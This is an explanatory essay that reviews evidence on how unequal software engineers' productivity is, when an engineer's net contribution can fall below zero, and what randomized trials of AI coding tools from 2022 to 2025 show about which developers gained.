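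Marritt, in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, explains that sampling only the upper tail of a bell curve gives a highly skewed result even though the whole population is not skewed. This effect doesn't explain large ratios, however. If scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and only people above 130 are sampled, most of them score just above the cutoff and progressively fewer have higher scores. Yet the top 1% of this group starts at about 153, only 17% above the cutoff. The most prolific agricultural researcher had 60 articles when the median was 1. Gaps that large need another explanation, such as differences in time, opportunity or credit for shared work.

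Marritt also cites Colby Kennedy Nesbitt's argument about baseball. Home runs are a count, so players who bat more often have more chances to hit them. Slugging percentage, which adjusts for how often a player bats, has a distribution much closer to normal.

Measurement can hide a skew as well as create one. Marritt puts the reliability of managers' performance ratings at about 0.52, so roughly half the variation between ratings is noise. He simulated a company that hired selectively, dismissed its lowest-rated staff and lost some of its best. The distribution of true ability no longer looked like a bell curve, but the ratings did once he added realistic noise. A company whose ratings follow a bell curve therefore can't conclude that its engineers' ability does too, especially if it told managers to rate on a curve. O'Boyle and Aguinis left out supervisors' ratings for that reason.

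The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Beck and colleagues defined performance as what people do, whereas O'Boyle and Aguinis defined it as the results of what people do. Aguinis and colleagues quote their critics as accepting that the output data had "vast departures from normality". The two sides dispute how much can be inferred from those counts about the people who produced the output.

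### Between a bell curve and a power law

*Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) later compared seven possible distributions on the 229 datasets from the cumulative-advantage paper, which included most of the 2012 samples and added jobs such as bank teller and call-center worker. The most likely distribution was either an exponential or a power law with an exponential cutoff in 171 datasets (75%), a lognormal in 13, a normal in 11 and a pure power law in only 5.

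Both of those distributions thin out faster at the top than a pure power law, so they include star performers but fewer extreme ones. An exponential distribution gives the top 10% about 33% of the output and the top 1% about 5.6%. Joo and colleagues' example of a pure power law, with an exponent $\alpha$ of 1.5, gives the top 10% of a thousand people 99.5% of the output. Aguinis and colleagues had estimated an average exponent of 3.35 for these datasets. A pure power law with that exponent would give the top 10% only 27% of the output and the top 1% about 7%.

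The low count for the lognormal may partly reflect how Joo and colleagues broke ties. When the data could not separate two distributions, they chose the less flexible one. They classed the lognormal as flexible, so it lost every tie with a power law with a cutoff. This rule decided the result for the computer scientists, because the data had not ruled out all but one distribution. On simulated data, the full procedure identified the right distribution 91% of the time, compared with 58% without the last tie-break. Even so, many of the 171 datasets might fit a lognormal about as well as the distribution chosen for them.

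In their 2017 paper, Joo and colleagues also tied each shape to a cause. Aguinis and colleagues had treated power laws as a sign of cumulative advantage in 2016, but Joo and colleagues linked feedback between past and future output to the lognormal, and power laws to sudden, unpredictable jumps. They attributed exponential tails to some people adding more output in each period than others. On that reading, most of the datasets show steady differences in pace, with little compounding. However, Shockley's model produces a lognormal without any feedback, so inferring a cause from a shape is risky.

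Aguinis and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing different kinds of jobs. Tails were heavier in jobs with more autonomy and in those where past work made further work easier, and thinner where something capped how much one person could produce. Software engineering has plenty of autonomy and no obvious cap, so these results suggest that its tail is fairly heavy. But the relationships were weak. Each feature explained less than a tenth of the variation in tail heaviness, and job complexity was not significantly related to it.

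### Who makes the commits

Kolassa, Riehle and Salim (2014) made the broadest count for software itself in *The Empirical Commit Frequency Distribution of Open Source Projects*. They analyzed 8.7 million commits by 47,548 people to 11,143 open-source projects, using a March 2008 snapshot that they estimated covered about 30% of active projects. The most active tenth of people averaged 28 commits a week and the next tenth 6.7. The middle two tenths each averaged between 1 and 1.5, and the least active tenth averaged 0.04, or about two a year.

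Adding up those averages shows how concentrated the activity was. A lognormal distribution with a $\sigma$ of about 1.62 reproduces that concentration closely, and does so better than a pure power law matched to the same top tenth.

| Share of weekly commits | Observed | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of people | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Top 20% | 78% | 78% | 72% |
| Top 30% | 86% | 86% | 79% |
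| Top 50% | 95% | 95% | 87% |

The averages can't show how commits are spread within the top tenth, so the extreme tail could still follow a power law. Either way, output is heavy-tailed by any reasonable standard, which fits the common observation that many projects depend on a few contributors.

Open-source contributors' commit rates also vary far more than programmers' speed. On a logarithmic scale, the variance is $0.51^2 \approx 0.26$ for Prechelt's typical work times and $1.62^2 \approx 2.6$ for commit rates. The variances of independent factors add on this scale, so if open-source contributors differ in speed about as much as the people in the experiments, and speed is unrelated to everything else that affects commit rates, speed accounts for only a tenth of the variance in commit rates. The other nine tenths must come from something that a timed task doesn't measure.

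The obvious possible explanation is the difference in hours worked. The top tenth of contributors committed code about 22 times as often as those in the middle, and someone paid to work on a project for 40 hours a week spends 20 times as long on it as someone who works on it for two. Commitment to the project matters too, since many contributors fix the one fault that bothers them and never come back.

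Commit counts can also credit the wrong person, because in many open-source projects only trusted members can add changes to the main code, and they commit patches that other people wrote. The data did not separate the author of a change from the person who committed it. Kolassa and colleagues thought the group who committed about ten times as often as the average were most likely these trusted members. Some of the engineers who seemed most productive were therefore credited partly for other people's work, and some of the people who wrote it don't appear in the data at all.

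Habits and project rules also affect commit rates. Of consecutive commits by the same person, 45% were less than an hour apart. Kolassa and colleagues suggest that people may have been splitting one contribution into several commits or rushing to fix a commit that had just broken something. Very high individual rates were more common in unpopular projects, perhaps because popular ones review changes more strictly, so an engineer could appear less productive on this measure after moving to a more popular project.

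Commit counts can still be useful within a company. One blogger, at Entropic Thoughts, reports that the rate of commits has been a rough but surprisingly good guide to individual developers' productivity in every organization he has been in. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible because colleagues tend to work similar hours under similar rules. For the same reason, commits should be less concentrated within a company than in open source, so open-source figures are a poor estimate of inequality within a team of full-time engineers.

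### From output to ability

Goedecke claimed that engineering *ability* is heavy-tailed, which is harder to show than that commit counts are skewed, because ability has no natural unit. Test designers scale IQ scores to follow a bell curve, but they could just as well scale them to follow a lognormal. If ability follows a bell curve and each extra point multiplies output by the same factor, output will be lognormal. Whether that ability is called "normal" or "heavy-tailed" then depends on the scale chosen.

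The claim can be tested if it means that output would still be heavy-tailed among engineers with the same task, tools and hours. Timed experiments come closest to those conditions, and they support only a mild version of the claim. With a $\sigma$ of 0.51, the top 10% produce 22% of the output, barely more than the 19% under a bell curve with the same quartiles. Much of the larger inequality in open source could disappear if everyone worked the same hours in the same role.

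Equalizing conditions can also remove differences that come from ability. If better engineers choose better problems, earn more trust or stay interested for longer, ability causes part of the variation in role and commitment. No study described here separates this effect of ability from the effects of luck and free time.

A modest spread of ability can also produce extreme differences in output when the work is hard enough. Only 15 of Jørgensen's 100 professionals solved the hardest task, so they produced all of the acceptable work on it. The result would be about the same if ability followed a bell curve and the task required ability about one standard deviation above the average. On a task that everyone could finish, those 15 might have looked only somewhat faster than the rest. If a company's most valuable problems are near the limit of what its engineers can do, a few engineers will solve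 nearly all of them, even if ability is distributed in an ordinary way.

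## How an engineer's net contribution can fall below zero

Completion times and commit counts can't fall below zero, so none of the evidence so far could have shown that an engineer does net harm. To find out whether some do, you have to subtract the time other people lose because of their work.

### A week that costs more than it produces

An engineer's net contribution is

$$N = V - (R + W + I + E + C).$$

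Here $V$ is the value of the work, measured in the hours a typical colleague would have needed to get the same result into use. The other terms are the hours colleagues spend reviewing the work ($R$), reworking it ($W$), responding to incidents it causes ($I$), explaining things to the engineer ($E$) and coordinating with them ($C$).

Suppose an engineer spends a week adding discounts to a company's invoices, and the finished feature is worth 20 hours. Colleagues spend 6 hours reviewing it, 10 rewriting parts of it and 8 dealing with an outage it causes. Leaving out explanation and coordination,

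$$N = 20 - 6 - 10 - 8 = -4.$$

The colleagues spent 24 hours to get something they could have built in 20. The formula leaves out the engineer's salary, so someone whose net contribution is 5 hours a week helps the team a little but still isn't worth their salary to the employer.

The team could respond in several ways. The figures below are also invented.

| | Usable work | Review | Rework | Incidents | Net |
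|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original week | 20 | 6 | 10 | 8 | −4 |
| Half as many changes | 10 | 3 | 5 | 4 | −2 |
| Closer review | 20 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Easier tasks | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 7 |

Making fewer changes reduces the loss, but if value and harm fall in proportion, the total stays negative until the engineer stops altogether. It becomes positive only if the engineer drops the worst changes or takes more care over the rest. Closer review is worthwhile whenever an extra hour of it saves more than an hour later, and here three extra hours save nine. Assigning easier tasks is the most efficient remedy in this example, because the team gives up 4 hours' worth of work to save 15 hours of colleagues' time. But that requires enough easier tasks and somebody else who can do the hard ones.

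Incidents tend to go to whoever knows the system best. If that person gets twice as much done per hour as a typical colleague, the 8 hours of incident response displace 16 hours of a typical colleague's work, and the net contribution falls to −12.

Good engineers' mistakes also take up their colleagues' time. According to *Defect Rates and Serialization*, from a talk about the development of Windows 2000, even the best developers check in at least two mistakes a year that stop the program from compiling or running. If one such mistake in the shared code takes 20 minutes from each of 30 colleagues, they lose 10 hours in total. An engineer who does this twice a year and is otherwise productive still has a net contribution well above zero.

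### Why ratios and weekly counts miss it

Ratios can mislead when an engineer's contribution is negative. Suppose a strong engineer contributes 20 hours a week, one colleague contributes −1 and another −10. The strong engineer's contribution is −20 times the first colleague's and −2 times the second's, so the ratio is closer to zero for the colleague who does more harm. The difference in hours does rank them correctly, at 21 for the first and 30 for the second. The blog post *let them have quake and the hotnot ratio* uses the possibility of negative ratios to argue against the standard tenfold claim. Lognormal and power-law curves also fail here, because they allow only positive values.

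Weekly output counts miss the problem because most of the costs arrive later and show up in other people's records. In the invented week, the engineer gets credit for the merged pull requests. The rewriting may appear the following week as a colleague's commits, and the outage a month later as a ticket that someone else closes. The reviewers simply look slow. (Research on AI tools describes a similar shift, with *The Fast and Spurious* (2025) reporting that effort moved from writing code to debugging and reviewing it.)

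*10x developers* (2019) imagines a programmer called Yohan whose managers think he is ten times as productive as anyone else, while his teammates get nothing done because they are cleaning up after him. Such a programmer can get credit for both the original work and the repairs. *[Off-Topic] Net Negative Producing Programmer* (2009) describes "cowboys" whom managers love for quickly fixing problems they had caused themselves.

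Writers disagree about whether net-negative programmers' output looks high or low. *Net Negative Producing Programmer*, a catalogue of bad practices, says their nominal output is at least average, whereas *The Net Negative Producing Programer* (2009) lists rarely checking in code as a warning sign. The 2009 article counts the commits and defect fixes of a team of six over about eight months, but relies on other evidence, such as missed estimates and high defect rates, to tell the supposed net-negative programmer from a new hire with similar numbers.

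Company records of repair work are often incomplete as well. According to Jones (2021) in *Software Quality Metrics*, many companies don't start recording defects or repair costs until testing begins, so their records leave out defects fixed earlier.

One alternative is to measure the team instead of the person. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why the Non-Superstar Might Be the Most Important Team Member* describes "plus/minus" analysis, borrowed from professional sports, which compares a team's results with and without a given member. This would include losses anywhere in the team, but software teams change members far less often than basketball teams do, so there would be fewer comparisons to make. The effect could also be small. If five colleagues contribute 30 hours each, adding the engineer from the invented week lowers the team's total from 150 to 146, or by less than 3%. A manager would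 struggle to detect that because individual developers' cycle times vary so much from month to month.

### Schulmeyer's three in ten

The term "net negative producing programmer" comes from the software quality writer G. Gordon Schulmeyer, who published an article under that title in 1992. *R0007/2026-03-19/C005* (2026), a fact-check of later claims about the article, quotes his definition: programmers who "insert enough spoilage to exceed the value of their production". He estimated that a team of ten might include up to three of them, and that up to half the team might qualify on projects with 30 to 60 defects per thousand lines of code. A second check, *R0007/2026-03-20/C005/SRC01/E01* (2026), traces the concept to a 1987 handbook and adds that Schulmeyer considered the chance of finding none in a team of ten "virtually nil".

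He reasoned that defects take time to repair, so a high enough defect rate cancels out the value of the code. Suppose a thousand lines are worth 100 hours. At 60 defects per thousand lines, the author's net contribution falls below zero if the average defect takes colleagues more than 1 hour and 40 minutes to repair. At 30 defects, the threshold is 3 hours and 20 minutes. A defect that a customer finds could plausibly take either amount of time.

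This shows that net-negative programmers are possible, but not that they make up three in ten. The two fact-checks confirm what Schulmeyer wrote, but neither describes a sample of programmers or a record of repair hours behind his estimate. The "virtually nil" chance that a team of ten has no net-negative programmers also depends on that estimate. If teams form at random, the chance is about 3% when three programmers in ten are net-negative, and about 35% when one in ten is.

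McConnell (1998), in *Dealing With Problem Programmers*, estimates that one in ten programmers is a "negative productivity programmer", based on people who failed to finish test assignments. These were 13 of the 166 participants in DeMarco and Lister's study and 6 of the 60 professionals whom Bill Curtis gave a simple debugging task. McConnell argues that on a real project somebody else would have to redo the unfinished work, and calculates that a random team of seven has about an even chance of including such a programmer.

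Having to redo an engineer's work doesn't by itself make their net contribution negative. If a colleague redoes a ten-hour task, the team spends ten hours it would have needed anyway. McConnell says that such programmers also create extra work by ignoring design standards and passing on defects, but he has no measurements of it. He also says that major problems with programmers almost always come from attitude rather than lack of skill, so a test of skill is poorly suited to counting them.

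No study has measured what share of software engineers is net-negative. The available figures are guesses, and they differ widely. An executive quoted in *AI Made Everyone Faster. But Faster Is Not Necessarily Better* (2026) put the share of people who subtract value in a large organization at 40%, four times McConnell's estimate. Bossavit (2010), in *Fact and folklore in software engineering*, called the notion "folkloric, but remarkable and provocative", and used it to question whether anyone had defined programmers' productivity properly. (He has since disowned the article in favor of his book.)

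### Evidence from defects

Programmers differ in how many defects they introduce. *Are You a Superprogrammer?* reports that 810 experienced developers, who wrote 8,000 programs, introduced about 120 defects per thousand lines on average, compared with 61.8 for the best quarter of developers, 28.9 for the best tenth and 11.2 for the top 1%.

By Schulmeyer's standard, even the best quarter of programmers would be working at the level of a high-defect project, probably because the two figures count different things. A count of every defect introduced includes those that the author fixes before anyone else sees the code, which make no work for colleagues. A developer who introduces 120 defects and removes 95% of them passes on 6, while one who introduces 60 and removes half passes on 30. The second developer has the lower defect rate but creates more work for the team. Nichols's very slow programmers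 are not good evidence of negative contribution either, because the time they lost was their own.

Studies of real projects have traced faults in shared code to the people who wrote them. *Influence of Technical and Social Factors for Introducing Bugs* (2018) found that, in most of the projects it examined, developers who had been active on more days introduced bugs in a smaller share of their commits. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014) found that developers who made faulty commits scored significantly lower than developers in general on a measure of commitment to the project, which combined how many commits they had made with how long they had been making them. However, *On Relating Technical, Social Factors, and the Introduction of Bugs* (2018) notes that earlier studies had reached contradictory conclusions about experience and buggy commits.

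These studies count faults but not the hours colleagues spent repairing them, so a misaligned button and a double charge on every customer's credit card each count as one bug. Calculating an engineer's net contribution would require both the repair time for each fault and the value of the engineer's sound work.

### Harmful colleagues in other jobs

Research on other occupations has estimated the harm one worker can do, but mostly through behavior rather than defective work. *AI Made Everyone Faster* cites a 2015 study of 50,000 workers by Michael Housman and Dylan Minor, who estimated that avoiding one "toxic" worker saved an employer $12,489, while hiring a performer from the top 1% added $5,303. Toxic workers often had above-average output, which supports the point that measuring output doesn't reveal the harm. But Housman and Minor used "toxic" to refer to misconduct, so they would not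 have counted an engineer who behaved well but designed databases badly.

According to the same essay, Will Felps, Terence Mitchell and Eliza Byington (2006) showed that one negative member lowers a team's performance by 30–40%. Their article reviews research on groups rather than reporting an experiment, so the figure is weak evidence about groups in general and even weaker evidence about software teams.

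### Engineers who do almost nothing

The same discussions often bring up a claim about a different problem. In 2024, the Stanford researcher Yegor Denisov-Blanch wrote on Twitter that about 9.5% of software engineers "do virtually nothing". He called them "ghost engineers" and defined them as those producing less than a tenth of the median engineer's output. Bilic Arar reports in *About 10% of developers ‘do virtually nothing’* that the share was 14% among remote workers and 6% among those in an office.

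A ghost engineer, who writes almost no code, gives colleagues almost nothing to review or repair, so the employer loses a salary but the team's output hardly changes. Removing a net-negative engineer without hiring a replacement saves the salary and also lets the team build more software.

The claim was also poorly documented. 404 Media's *Are Overemployed ‘Ghost Engineers’ Making Six Figures to Do Nothing?* reported that the group had data on more than 50,000 engineers at hundreds of companies, but had published nothing about ghost engineers beyond a few graphs on Twitter. An earlier paper described the algorithm, which estimates, among other things, how hard a problem was and how long the code took to write. Denisov-Blanch told 404 Media that the analysis excluded people whose companies said their jobs went beyond writing code. When his team asked companies about engineers the algorithm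 had flagged, some companies investigated and replied that the person was fine, while others were very surprised.

A 9.5% share of ghost engineers is not surprising if roles and hours vary enough. A lognormal distribution as wide as the one for open-source commits puts about 8% of people below a tenth of the median, while one as narrow as the distribution for timed tasks puts almost nobody there. The ghost engineers may therefore differ from their colleagues mainly in how they spend their time, whether on a second job, mentoring or meetings.

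### The person or the circumstances

The harm an engineer does depends on the task and the team as well as the person, and this is the most important objection to calling an engineer net-negative. Goedecke concedes much of this, since he thinks many engineers who seem weak would do well, or even excel, in a setting that suited them. The Linux finding fits that view, because people who have done little work on a project have had less chance to learn how its parts interact.

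Working conditions can also make a competent engineer's contribution temporarily negative. Kansas State University's *Software Project Management* says that long periods of overtime do this, because tired programmers make errors that take longer to fix than the extra hours saved. In *Unhappy Developers* (2017), developers said that unhappiness led them to take shortcuts and write sloppier code. *Happiness and the productivity of software engineers* (2019) reports that some became so unproductive that they were destructive. The developers were describing their own bad days, so their accounts show that the problem can be temporary but not how often it is.

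New hires are the clearest case. Suppose a new hire takes 10 hours a week of the team's time for eight weeks, mostly for explanations, and then contributes 15 hours a week. The team makes up the 80 hours a little over five weeks after that. A manager who judged the new hire after a month would see only the loss, and inadequate onboarding would make it last longer.

When review is poor, it is hard to say who is responsible for a loss. The formula counts the whole 8-hour outage against the author, but a reviewer approved the change and the team's tests failed to catch the fault. With better tests, the same code might have given the engineer a positive net contribution for the week.

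A team still loses time when the cause is a bad match or weak tests, but dismissing the engineer leaves that cause in place for the next person. Goedecke thinks that the best engineers do good work in a wide variety of environments. If he is right, some engineers need favorable circumstances much more than others do, and a team that can't provide those circumstances will still lose time on the engineers who need them.

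## Randomized trials: who gained from the first AI coding tools

The differences described so far are between engineers working without AI. Randomized trials can test whether an AI tool changes those differences. Because the trials assign the tool by chance, their results aren't skewed by which engineers choose to use it. The trials below cover early tools, from autocomplete in 2022 to interactive agents in 2025.

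### Copilot and a toy web server, 2022

In May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot became generally available, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited 95 professional programmers through the freelancing site Upwork for *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023). They gave 45 of them Copilot and asked everyone to write a toy web server, a program that reads a request for a page and returns either the right file or an error code. Participants were done when their code passed twelve automatic tests. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

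Among those who finished, the programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161. That is a 55.8% reduction in time, which means the Copilot group worked about 2.3 times as fast. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, ran from 21% to 89%.

Peng and colleagues also reported that less experienced programmers benefited more. The benefit shrank by about 8 minutes for each extra year of experience (p = 0.063). If experience made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5%. Experience was also one of eight characteristics they examined in a small sample.

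A second problem is that they seem to have measured the benefit in minutes. Suppose Copilot halves everybody's time. A beginner who needed four hours for a task saves two, while an expert who needed two hours saves only one. Over an eight-hour day, the expert goes from 4 tasks to 8 and the beginner from 2 to 4. The expert is still twice as productive, and the absolute gap in their output has grown from 2 tasks to 4. Beginners can therefore save more minutes than experts while the ratio between their productivity stays the same.

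There was stronger evidence that programmers who coded more hours a day gained more (p = 0.017). If people who spend more of their day coding also tend to be better at it, this result points in the opposite direction from the one about experience.

### Copilot at three companies, 2022–2023

The gains for newer hires and junior staff that Walsh described come from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026). It combines experiments that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran on 4,867 of their developers. Microsoft and Accenture offered Copilot to a randomly chosen group several months before everyone else. The manufacturer invited its teams to use it in random order over about six weeks.

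Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. The interval is wide for such a large sample, partly because developers complete few pull requests. Microsoft's developers averaged less than one a week before the trial.

Another reason is that many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the group with access signed up in the first two weeks, and the company had to send reminders. Over the first 29 weeks, developers with access completed about 4% more pull requests than those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the whole difference came from the minority who were using Copilot, their output rose by about 22% on average. Cui and colleagues used the same reasoning to reach their 26% estimate, but gave more weight to the periods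 when the two groups differed most in their use of the tool.

The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero. Accenture had also abandoned an earlier trial after laying off 42% of the participants. That trial's estimate was −39%, again with a very large margin of error, and including it would lower the combined figure to 21%.

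Only Microsoft had data on who gained. Cui and colleagues split its developers at the median separately by time at the company, job level and number of pull requests before the trial. In each split, they found that an offer of Copilot raised output more in the lower half. Walsh reports gains of 27% to 39% for recent hires and junior developers, and 8% to 13% for more senior ones.

The comparison by earlier output is the most relevant to weak engineers. Some developers with few pull requests before the trial had just had a bad few months, but random assignment put such developers in both groups, so their recovery cancels out when you compare the groups. In studies without a control group, this recovery can look like a benefit of AI.

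It is less clear why the lower half gained more. By the end of the period studied, 81.6% of newer hires had tried Copilot, compared with 72.1% of longer-serving developers. That difference is too small to explain why the newer hires' gains were several times as large, although they may have used the tool more heavily. They may also have spent more of their week coding, since Cui and colleagues note that senior managers code less. Autocomplete doesn't help with work such as meetings, so a senior engineer's small gain may reflect the job rather than ability.

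At Microsoft, the share of reviewers who approved a given pull request rose by about 10%, so the extra pull requests were not obviously worse. At Accenture, however, the success rate of builds (attempts to turn the code into a runnable program) fell by 17%.

### Google's internal tools, 2024

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 96 Google engineers, run that summer. Half could use three AI features, which completed code, adapted pasted code to its surroundings and wrote code from a request in plain English. The task was closer to ordinary work than writing a toy web server. Participants started from ten files of unfamiliar code and had to add a service that logged messages, then update the tests and get them to pass.

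Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without it took 114. After adjusting for seniority, hours of coding and previous use of AI tools, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time by 21%. The confidence interval ran from a 40% reduction to a 3% increase, so the estimate was not statistically significant (p = 0.086).

Google's senior engineers were faster in general, by about 15% for each step up in job level. They also seemed to gain slightly more from AI than junior engineers did, but the p-value was 0.706, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 70% of the time. Paradis and colleagues suggest that AI is "not yet able to close a skill gap" on complex tasks, but their data are also consistent with AI narrowing the gap.

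Most trials are too small to show which engineers gained more, because comparing two groups' gains takes far more people than detecting an average gain. In Google's trial of 96 engineers, the standard error of AI's average effect was 0.14 on a logarithmic scale. When Paradis and colleagues compared AI's effect on engineers who coded at least five hours a day with its effect on those who coded less, the standard error of the difference was 0.29. Halving a standard error takes four times as many participants, so measuring the difference as precisely as the average would take nearly 400 engineers. The estimated saving was 35% for the heavy coders and 13% for the others, but a gap of that size could still be chance. The gap is in the same direction as the result for heavy coders in the 2022 Copilot experiment.

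### Spreading what strong workers know

Weaker workers also gained more, in percentage terms, in two studies of other jobs. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as they got access to an AI assistant, and the agents resolved 15% more issues an hour. Less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality. An earlier version of the paper put the gain for novices and low-skilled agents at 34%. The agents got access in stages and not at random, so this evidence is somewhat weaker than evidence from a randomized trial. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group. According to Cui and colleagues, productivity on 18 tasks modeled on the consultants' daily work rose by 12% to 25%, and those who had started out weaker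 gained more.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the AI model spreads the best practices of the most skilled workers to everyone else. The most skilled gain little because they already work that way. The same could happen in programming. The toy web server had to return error 404 when a file was missing and report the correct length of each response. A programmer who has written a server before knows how to do both, but Copilot can save others from having to look it up.

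A tool that shares knowledge affects the gap between engineers differently from one that only saves typing. Suppose a strong engineer completes 10 tasks a week and a weak one completes 4. A tool that only saves typing might make both 50% faster, so they complete 15 and 6. The ratio stays at 2.5, but the difference grows from 6 tasks to 9. A tool that shares knowledge might instead enable anyone to complete at least 7 tasks a week. Only the weak engineer improves, so the ratio falls to about 1.4 and the difference to 3 tasks. Real tools presumably do some of both.

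If this explanation is right, the gains should disappear when the engineer knows more than the tool. They could turn into losses, because it takes time to read and reject bad suggestions. The three trials of coding tools described so far did not test this, but a 2025 trial came close.

### Experts in their own code, 2025

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, wanted to test AI on real work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) argued in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that tasks like the toy web server are unrepresentative and probably resemble much of the code that AI models learn from. They recruited 16 developers from large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

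Each developer listed real tasks they needed to do, most of them short enough to finish in a couple of hours. A random draw with even odds decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a chat window and an agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The developers completed 246 tasks in all.

The tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterward they still thought it had saved 20%. Participants in Peng and colleagues' trial underestimated Copilot's benefit, putting it at 35% when the measured time saving was 56%. Engineers' impressions are therefore poor evidence of who gains from AI.

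Becker and colleagues measured the time spent on tasks that the developers had defined in advance. When the developers could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour they had expected a task to take, so a study that counted lines would have reported a large gain from the same work.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. AI slowed them more on tasks they knew better, as you would expect if it helps mainly by supplying knowledge the user lacks. However, Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes of the slowdown and warned against drawing strong conclusions about any one of them, because they had too little data to test each separately.

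This trial can't show whether AI helps strong engineers less than weak ones, because no weak engineers took part. The result about familiarity compares different tasks, so it concerns task expertise. A newcomer to the same projects might have gained a lot from AI, which would have narrowed the gap between newcomers and experts. Or the newcomer might have accepted bad suggestions that the experts caught, and lost even more time than they did. Becker and colleagues thought AI might well speed up developers in small new projects or unfamiliar code, but they didn't test this.

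### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading among open-source developers. METR (2026) reported data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The 10 developers who returned from the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

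METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours" if doing them by hand would take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common.

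Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI saves 1 hour on seven of them and 8 hours on the other three, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 10%, or 7 hours out of 70.

Timekeeping was also a problem because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and then struggled to say how long the original task had taken.

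The trial did not compare strong and weak engineers, but refusals could have distorted that comparison too. METR thinks it is missing the most active users of AI. Their absence hides gains among either strong or weak engineers, depending on which group they tend to belong to, and the trial offers no way to tell.

The new developers worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, where Becker and colleagues had thought AI might help more. Their estimated time saving was smaller than the returning developers', but the confidence intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalyzed the data and estimated a 6% speedup overall. The estimate was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. The largest estimate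 for any individual was 25%. TFD did not compare developers by skill.

METR has also tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI, including a survey of 349 technical workers (METR, 2026). The median answer was that AI made them 3 times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value when people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with, such as building a dashboard that their project doesn't much need. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their gains in the first trial, reported the smallest increases in value of any group.

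METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used an AI model to estimate how long seven staff members' tasks would have taken without AI. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the true gain. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Starting from this figure, METR's Thomas Kwa calculated in July 2026 that coding agents had more than doubled Anthropic researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree. All these estimates depend on a judgment of what would have happened without AI, which developers got wrong in 2025.

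### What the studies mean by experience

These trials are hard to combine because they measured experience differently, and some didn't compare people by experience at all. The table converts time savings into changes in output per hour, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The figure for the three companies is for pull requests per week.

| Trial | Tools | Change in output | Measure of experience |
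|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Copilot, 2022 | +126% (+27% to +809%) | Years of coding |
| Cui and colleagues | Copilot, 2022–2023 | +26% (+6% to +46%) | Time at company, job level, earlier pull requests |
| Paradis and colleagues | Google's internal tools, 2024 | +27% (−3% to +67%) | Job level |
| Becker and colleagues | Cursor with Claude, early 2025 | −16% (−28% to −2%) | Familiarity with the task; all were experts |
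| METR, returning developers | Various, from August 2025 | +22% (−8% to +61%) | None reported |
| METR, new developers | Various, from August 2025 | +4% (−8% to +18%) | None reported |

The wider literature is no more consistent. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 27 studies of how AI assistants affect developers' productivity. Only 15 discussed any background factor that might have influenced their results, and only 6 discussed the developers' experience. The studies mentioned 44 such factors, 21 of which appeared in only one paper. Some of the other studies may have recorded experience without discussing it, but this doesn't help readers compare their results.

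Wittig and colleagues conclude that junior developers appear to benefit more, while the findings for senior developers conflict. Some studies found smaller gains for seniors, one found that only experienced developers benefited, and another found that seniors' productivity fell. The evidence about juniors is also weaker than it looks, because one of the five studies they cite for it appears to be METR's 2025 trial, which had no junior participants.

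### The ratio gap and the absolute gap

The best evidence that early AI tools narrowed the ratio between more and less productive developers' output comes from Microsoft's trial, where developers who had produced less beforehand gained more from being offered Copilot. The 2022 web-server experiment adds little because its result was borderline and was measured in minutes rather than as a ratio. Google's trial was too small to show a difference in either direction.

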